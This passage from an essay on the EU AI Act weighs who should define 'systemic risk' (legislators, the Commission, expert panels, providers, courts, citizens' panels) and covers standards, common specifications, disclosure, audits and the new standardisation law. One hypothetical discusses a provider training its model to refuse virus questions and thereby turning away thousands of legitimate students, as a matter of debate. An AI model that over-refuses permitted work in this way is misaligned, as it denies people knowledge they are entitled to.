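| Parliament and Council | Highest | Mostly borrowed | Months at best, usually years | Heavy lobbying, but public votes | Needs a new law |
| Commission | Indirect | Good | Weeks for guidelines, longer for binding acts | Open to pressure from companies and foreign governments | Easy for guidelines |
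| Scientific panel | None | Very high on models, lower on society | Weeks | Good if members declare their ties | Easy, if anyone acts on its advice |
| Standards bodies | Very little | High on engineering | Years | Weak where companies can afford more experts | Slow |
| Providers | None | Highest on their own models | Days | None, since they are the interested party | Easy for them, hard for everyone else |
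| Courts | Indirect, through the law they apply | Legal | Years | Highest | Needs a new case or a new law |
| Citizens' panels | Disputed | Borrowed from witnesses | Months | Good, though organisers choose the witnesses | Needs a new panel |

The case for letting Parliament and Council define systemic risk is that voters can remove the people who get the definition wrong. The consumer group ANEC wants standardisation to remain "a technical tool that follows political decisions". EU product law sometimes works that way. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the example of a law on watercraft that sets maximum noise levels, including 75 decibels for the most powerful engines. A standards committee then only has to settle how to measure the noise. But loss of control over a model, unlike noise, has no accepted unit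 of measurement.

The AI Act took more than three years, which supports the usual objection that legislators are slow, but the amendments of July 2026 took only about eight months from the Commission's proposal. Parliament and Council can evidently act quickly when companies face a deadline, but no comparable deadline requires them to revisit Article 3(65).

The Commission has supporters on opposite sides of the debate. Ebers (2024) criticises much of the Act in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the industry association CCIA, but thinks that guidelines, delegated acts, codes and standards give the Commission enough tools to fix the Act's faults and keep it current. ANEC wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that standards respect fundamental rights, and to use a permanent multidisciplinary team instead of outside consultants.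 The difficulty is that the Commission would then write, interpret and enforce the definition.

Khutsishvili's call for multidisciplinary bodies to revise the Act's categories comes closest to giving a scientific panel the power to define systemic risk. The AI Office's panel of 60 experts could respond to a new danger within weeks. But a specialist in biosecurity has no special standing to decide how much discrimination is tolerable. The panel would probably work better as an adviser whose recommendations the Commission must follow or publicly reject, as with the European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations on finance.

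EU product law offers an argument for giving providers the power to define. De Cooman (2025), in *La légitimité de la standardisation de l’équité*, quotes a 2008 decision under which the manufacturer is "best placed" to assess its product because it knows the design and production process in detail. He asks why that should hold for fundamental rights. A developer knows how it trained its model, but it has no special insight into what a rejected job applicant should have to accept.

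Critics want judges to be able to strike down a bad definition, though hardly anyone wants judges to write one. De Cooman argues that AI standards lack the two safeguards that the Court of Justice has required elsewhere: clear limits on the delegated power and judicial review of how the private body uses it. Judges are hard to lobby, but they have to wait for a case, and the Court of Justice takes about a year and a half to answer a question.

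Citizens' panels have no formal role in defining systemic risk. Belgium held one on AI in the EU in 2024, with 60 randomly chosen people meeting over three weekends. Supporters argue that ordinary people have no product to sell and can weigh a trade-off, such as more false alarms against fewer missed dangers, once experts have explained it. The main objection is that nobody elected the panel members and nobody can remove them. A panel's work also depends on which questions the organisers choose. A panel could reasonably advise on how much discrimination is acceptable, but it would be a poor judge of whether a test measures discrimination well.

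### Companies as regulators

Palumbo compares the AI Act with the DSA and argues, for three reasons, that both give providers a "quasi-regulatory" task.

Data protection law makes companies assess risks to fundamental rights, but those rights have an established legal meaning. "Civic discourse" and "public security" are much vaguer, and political parties disagree about them. A company that assesses a risk to civic discourse has to decide, at least in part, what healthy civic discourse is.

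The task also affects other people's rights. Palumbo's main example is a platform that restricts lawful posts because it considers them disinformation. The platform has to balance its users' freedom of expression, the public's interest in fair elections and its own freedom to do business. Because the posts are lawful, the restriction rests almost entirely on the platform's judgement about a risk that the law requires it to manage.

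Finally, public and private decisions become hard to tell apart. The Commission can influence a company before and after the company acts, and not always openly, so a user who objects to a restriction may be unable to find out whether the company or the Commission wanted it.

In the EU, discretion of this kind normally belongs to the legislature or the executive. Palumbo worries that companies will choose whatever suits them commercially, and that managers will settle questions that need democratic debate. Griffin (2025) also makes the second point in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*. Palumbo asks whether the *Meroni* limits on delegation apply and whether the arrangement respects the rule of law, but leaves both questions to further research. His shorter piece, *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (2025), has a bolder subtitle, which includes the claim that EU risk-based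 regulation "can go too far".

Most of his evidence comes from platforms, but an AI example is easy to construct. Suppose a provider trains its model to refuse detailed questions about viruses. In a year, this hinders a handful of would-be attackers and turns away 20,000 students and researchers. The provider is restricting access to scientific knowledge to protect public security, and the students had no say in it.

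There are decent replies to Palumbo. He acknowledges that no EU court has confirmed that platforms must restrict lawful speech, and that another scholar, Martin Husovec, reads the duty more narrowly. A model provider could refuse questions about viruses even without the AI Act. *Meroni* concerned an institution that handed over its own powers, whereas the AI Act requires companies to control dangers they create. EU law has long required chemical plant operators to assess their own accident risks, and lawyers usually call that regulation rather than delegation.

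Palumbo could answer that everyone agrees an explosion at a chemical plant is bad. That answer works well for risks to civic discourse or "society as a whole", but less well for biological weapons, where people also agree about the harm and the provider mostly has to judge how much caution is enough. His argument is therefore weakest for the weapons risks on the Code's compulsory list and strongest for many of the risks that the Code leaves to each provider.

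### When sound methods disagree

A separate difficulty is the convergence problem, which Hacker and colleagues take from the philosophers Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario (2025). Sound methods from different disciplines can give incompatible accounts of systemic risk, with no principled way to choose between them.

As Palumbo explains the philosophers' argument, the cause is that nobody has a unified theory of society as an interconnected system. In the study of dynamical systems, a system is a set of connected parts that function as a unit, and systemic risk is the danger that one part's failure will spread to the rest. These definitions fit a power grid or a banking sector fairly well, but it is much less clear what the parts of civic discourse are, or how anyone would know that it had failed.

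Here is an invented example. Five million people get their news from a chatbot, and its provider asks three experts whether it poses a systemic risk:

- A computer scientist checks 10,000 answers, finds that 1% are wrong and calls the risk low. Her advice is to reduce the errors further.
- A sociologist surveys users, finds that a third have stopped reading newspapers and calls the risk high. He wants the chatbot to give shorter answers and send people to the original articles.
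- A lawyer looks for people whose rights the chatbot has violated and finds none, so she sees no reason to change anything.

All three may have done good work, but the provider cannot simply combine their advice, because a more accurate chatbot gives people even less reason to read a newspaper.

Palumbo finds a similar split in how people understand risks to fundamental rights. A provider could look for violations of individual rights, or for damage to the social conditions those rights depend on. He thinks the law covers both, but accepts that other readings are plausible and that choosing between them is partly a normative question.

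More expertise would help with some of the factual questions. The sociologist's survey does not prove that the chatbot caused people to give up newspapers, since people who had already given them up may have turned to the chatbot. A better study could settle that, and the experts might then agree on the facts, but they would still have to decide whether a country with accurate chatbots and few newspapers has suffered harm. An economist and a historian might well give two more answers to that question. A panel of computer scientists alone would agree more easily, but mainly because it excluded the other disciplines.

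Expertise is an even weaker answer to Palumbo, because his objection is about authority. Even if a company knew exactly how many attacks its refusals prevented, it would have no mandate to decide how many students it could refuse in order to prevent them. Better tests could reduce the conflict, though, by helping the model refuse fewer students by mistake.

A decision is still possible despite the convergence problem. Parliaments often vote on questions that have no principled answer, such as how fast people may drive. But the problem undermines any claim that experts have found the one correct list of systemic risks. Whoever decides should therefore publish the analyses they rejected, so that a later decision-maker can return to them. Palumbo notes that regulators could also tolerate several methods for a while. That would encourage research but let a provider pick whichever method gave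 the mildest result.

### The case for the present arrangement

Since 1985, the EU has kept most technical detail out of its product laws, which set "essential requirements" and leave standards bodies to work out how to meet them. Galvagna explains that the EU adopted this approach because legislation was too slow for industry. Filling in the detail also takes technical skill, a point the European Commission made when defending industry's role in JTC 21. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, note that general wording in a law goes out of date more slowly and that standards bodies can work with their counterparts abroad. They worry about the result but concede that it is easier to criticise legislators for leaving hard questions to others than to find another solution.

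There is a strong case for setting technical criteria outside Parliament. A test of hacking skill may become useless within months, once every leading model passes it, and Parliament cannot vote on each replacement. Developers have also run more of these tests on frontier models than anyone else.

Speed, however, is an odd argument for standards bodies. The Brussels Times reports that a European standard takes six years on average, almost twice as long as the AI Act took. Guidelines and the Code are quicker to produce.

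The defence also barely applies to value judgements. The amount of discrimination that people should accept does not change with every new model, so legislators could settle it once and leave the tests to others. In practice, values and tests are hard to separate completely, because choosing a test often means choosing which harm to look for.

The AI Act already has a compromise for its high-risk category. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to the list by delegated act, and Parliament or the Council can reject the addition. The Code's list of four risks has no such procedure. Legislators could move that list into an annex to the Act and let the Commission update it the same way. This would give elected politicians a veto over additions such as discrimination, and would fit well with Hacker and colleagues' proposal to define the risk separately from the companies that must address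 it. However, each change would be delayed by three to six months, and companies would lose the flexibility of a voluntary code.

### Rules written by the Commission

If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. They give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A company that ignores them must show that its own solution is at least as good. The Act treats them as an exceptional fallback. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of the following must have happened:

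- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standard is late;
- it does not comply with the request;
- it does not deal well enough with fundamental rights.

There must also be no cited standard on the subject, and no prospect of one within a reasonable time.

Common specifications would fix one clear defect of private standards, that nobody answers publicly for the value choices hidden in them. The Commission would be the author of the specifications, member states would vote on them in committee, and people could challenge them as acts of an EU institution.

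In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman why it was not planning any common specifications. It said it values standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society, and that it wanted to support JTC 21's work instead of replacing it. It promised to reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The high-risk duties have since been postponed, which makes waiting easier to defend, but the Commission would still need to start drafting well before December 2027.

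The Commission can use Article 41 for the Article 55 duties on systemic-risk models only after it has requested a standard for them, and it does not appear to have done so yet. It could also impose common rules under Article 56 if the AI Office found the Code inadequate, but that finding seems unlikely now that the Commission has approved the Code.

Common specifications have considerable drawbacks. The AI Office would need enough staff to write technical rules as well as enforce them. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, warns of fragmentation and uncertainty if the EU extends such specifications to more laws before reforming the standards system, and points to unresolved copyright questions. The European Parliament also has no veto over common specifications. In a text on their use in a different product law, it sought the right to send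 the Commission a detailed explanation of what was wrong with a specification. The Commission would have to assess the explanation but could leave the specification unchanged. A similar right under the AI Act would impose little burden, but it would also give Parliament little control.

### Disclosure and benchmarks

Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma for standards bodies. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to decide for themselves what fairness requires, but they may wait forever for everyone with an interest to agree.

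Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, of Oxford, discuss the same choice in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024) and recommend a way around it. Standards bodies have tended to handle such questions by recording whatever consensus already existed. The three fear that doing so again would create a false sense of safety and leave developers to settle the hard questions later. They propose that standards instead require "ethical disclosure by default", meaning minimum tests, documentation and public reporting. People closer to where the system is used would then make the ethical decision.

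For hiring software, a standard might require the provider to report the share of men and women the tool shortlists, and the share of *qualified* men and women it shortlists. An employer and its works council could then see that a tool did well on one measure and badly on the other, and choose accordingly. This would solve the problem of hidden choices. Providers would have to do some testing, and employers and staff would need time to understand the results. It also assumes that staff have some power over the employer, which they lack in many firms.

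Disclosure suits systemic risk less well. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims could include people who have never used the model, and no local group could accept the risk on their behalf. The best equivalent would be for providers to publish their risk limits and their reasons for leaving a risk out, so that Parliament and the public could object. Providers would have to withhold details that might help an attacker.

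In March 2023, during the negotiations on the Act, Galvagna suggested a public benchmarking institute. She expected JTC 21 to concentrate on procedures and paperwork, and the institute would address the substantive questions that the committee avoided or answered badly. The final Act went less far, as Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks.

Such an institute would make regulators less dependent on tests that developers design. It would need a budget, and salaries high enough to compete with AI companies for staff. It would not have a democratic mandate either, so it should probably set out options and leave the choice to others. For example, it could report that a five-point limit on the gap between men and women would exclude eight of the ten hiring tools on the market, while a ten-point limit would exclude three. Legislators could vote on those limits without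 understanding the test in detail.

Galvagna would also give more civil society groups a funded place in standard-setting and create a central hub to support them. She interviewed only a small number of experts, most of whom saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time it takes and the dominance of industry. She doubts that wider participation alone would supply the legal and political guidance the drafters need.

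### Audits and help for victims

*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, concentrates on correcting mistakes. Most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, and the paper calls for independent audits before and after launch, with a register of the results. It also says audits should involve the communities a system affects, who may notice harms that technical tests miss.

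Their evidence is that outsiders often find what internal checks miss. They cite Rotterdam's software for detecting welfare fraud, which journalists investigated, and Workday's tool for screening job applicants. They overstate the Workday case, in which a US court had allowed a collective claim about age discrimination to go ahead but had not found that the tool discriminated.

With audits, companies would no longer assess their own work. But audits cost money, delay launches, and work only if the auditor looks beyond the documents. De Cooman cites the breast implant scandal, in which a French manufacturer used industrial silicone although a German body had certified its products. The implants affected some 400,000 women worldwide. Two of the nine people who wrote the Weizenbaum paper work for a subsidiary of TÜV, a certification group that might expect to sell such audits. This connection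 is a reason to ask who would pay the auditors and who would check them, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

Berendt and colleagues also want governments to fund organisations that help people to complain and sue. Their model is HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse and coordinates legal action. This would be cheap compared with most of the other reforms, and it might lead to court cases that clarify the Act's vague terms. But lawyers cannot win compensation for harms the law does not recognise, so funding would help victims of discrimination most where they can already rely on equality law.

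Most of these proposals concern high-risk systems, although Berendt and colleagues also recommend audits with affected communities for other AI systems that have large effects on society. Of these proposals, the register of audits would be the most useful for systemic-risk models. If several audits found the same harm in different companies' models, the Commission would find it hard to justify leaving that harm off the Code's list.

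### The new standardisation law

Legislators are now considering only one of these reforms, the Commission's October 2026 proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012. The Commission aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times, it would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it can use common specifications and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the system. Other organisations could contribute to standards alongside CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Adach, who writes for a group that promotes open-source software, adds that the plan includes a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence. She expects open-source developers to benefit.

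The proposal mainly addresses slow standard-setting and, to a lesser extent, the dominance of large companies. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that it would increase the representation of smaller firms. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three business groups representing these firms welcome the aims but ask for a stronger voice. ANEC accepts that standards should arrive on time but insists that speed must not reduce inclusiveness or transparency.

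ANEC's concern seems justified, because consumer groups and trade unions have few experts and need time to read drafts. More organisations writing standards would also mean more meetings for these groups to attend, and companies might take their ideas to whichever organisation was most receptive. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring every contributing organisation to publish who employs its experts, much as the Ombudsman has encouraged for JTC 21.

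Even if it took only four years, a standard for systemic-risk models would arrive several model generations after the Commission had asked for it. The new law could make standards more suitable for lasting matters, such as how to document a test, but it would help less with a list of dangers that may need to change every year.
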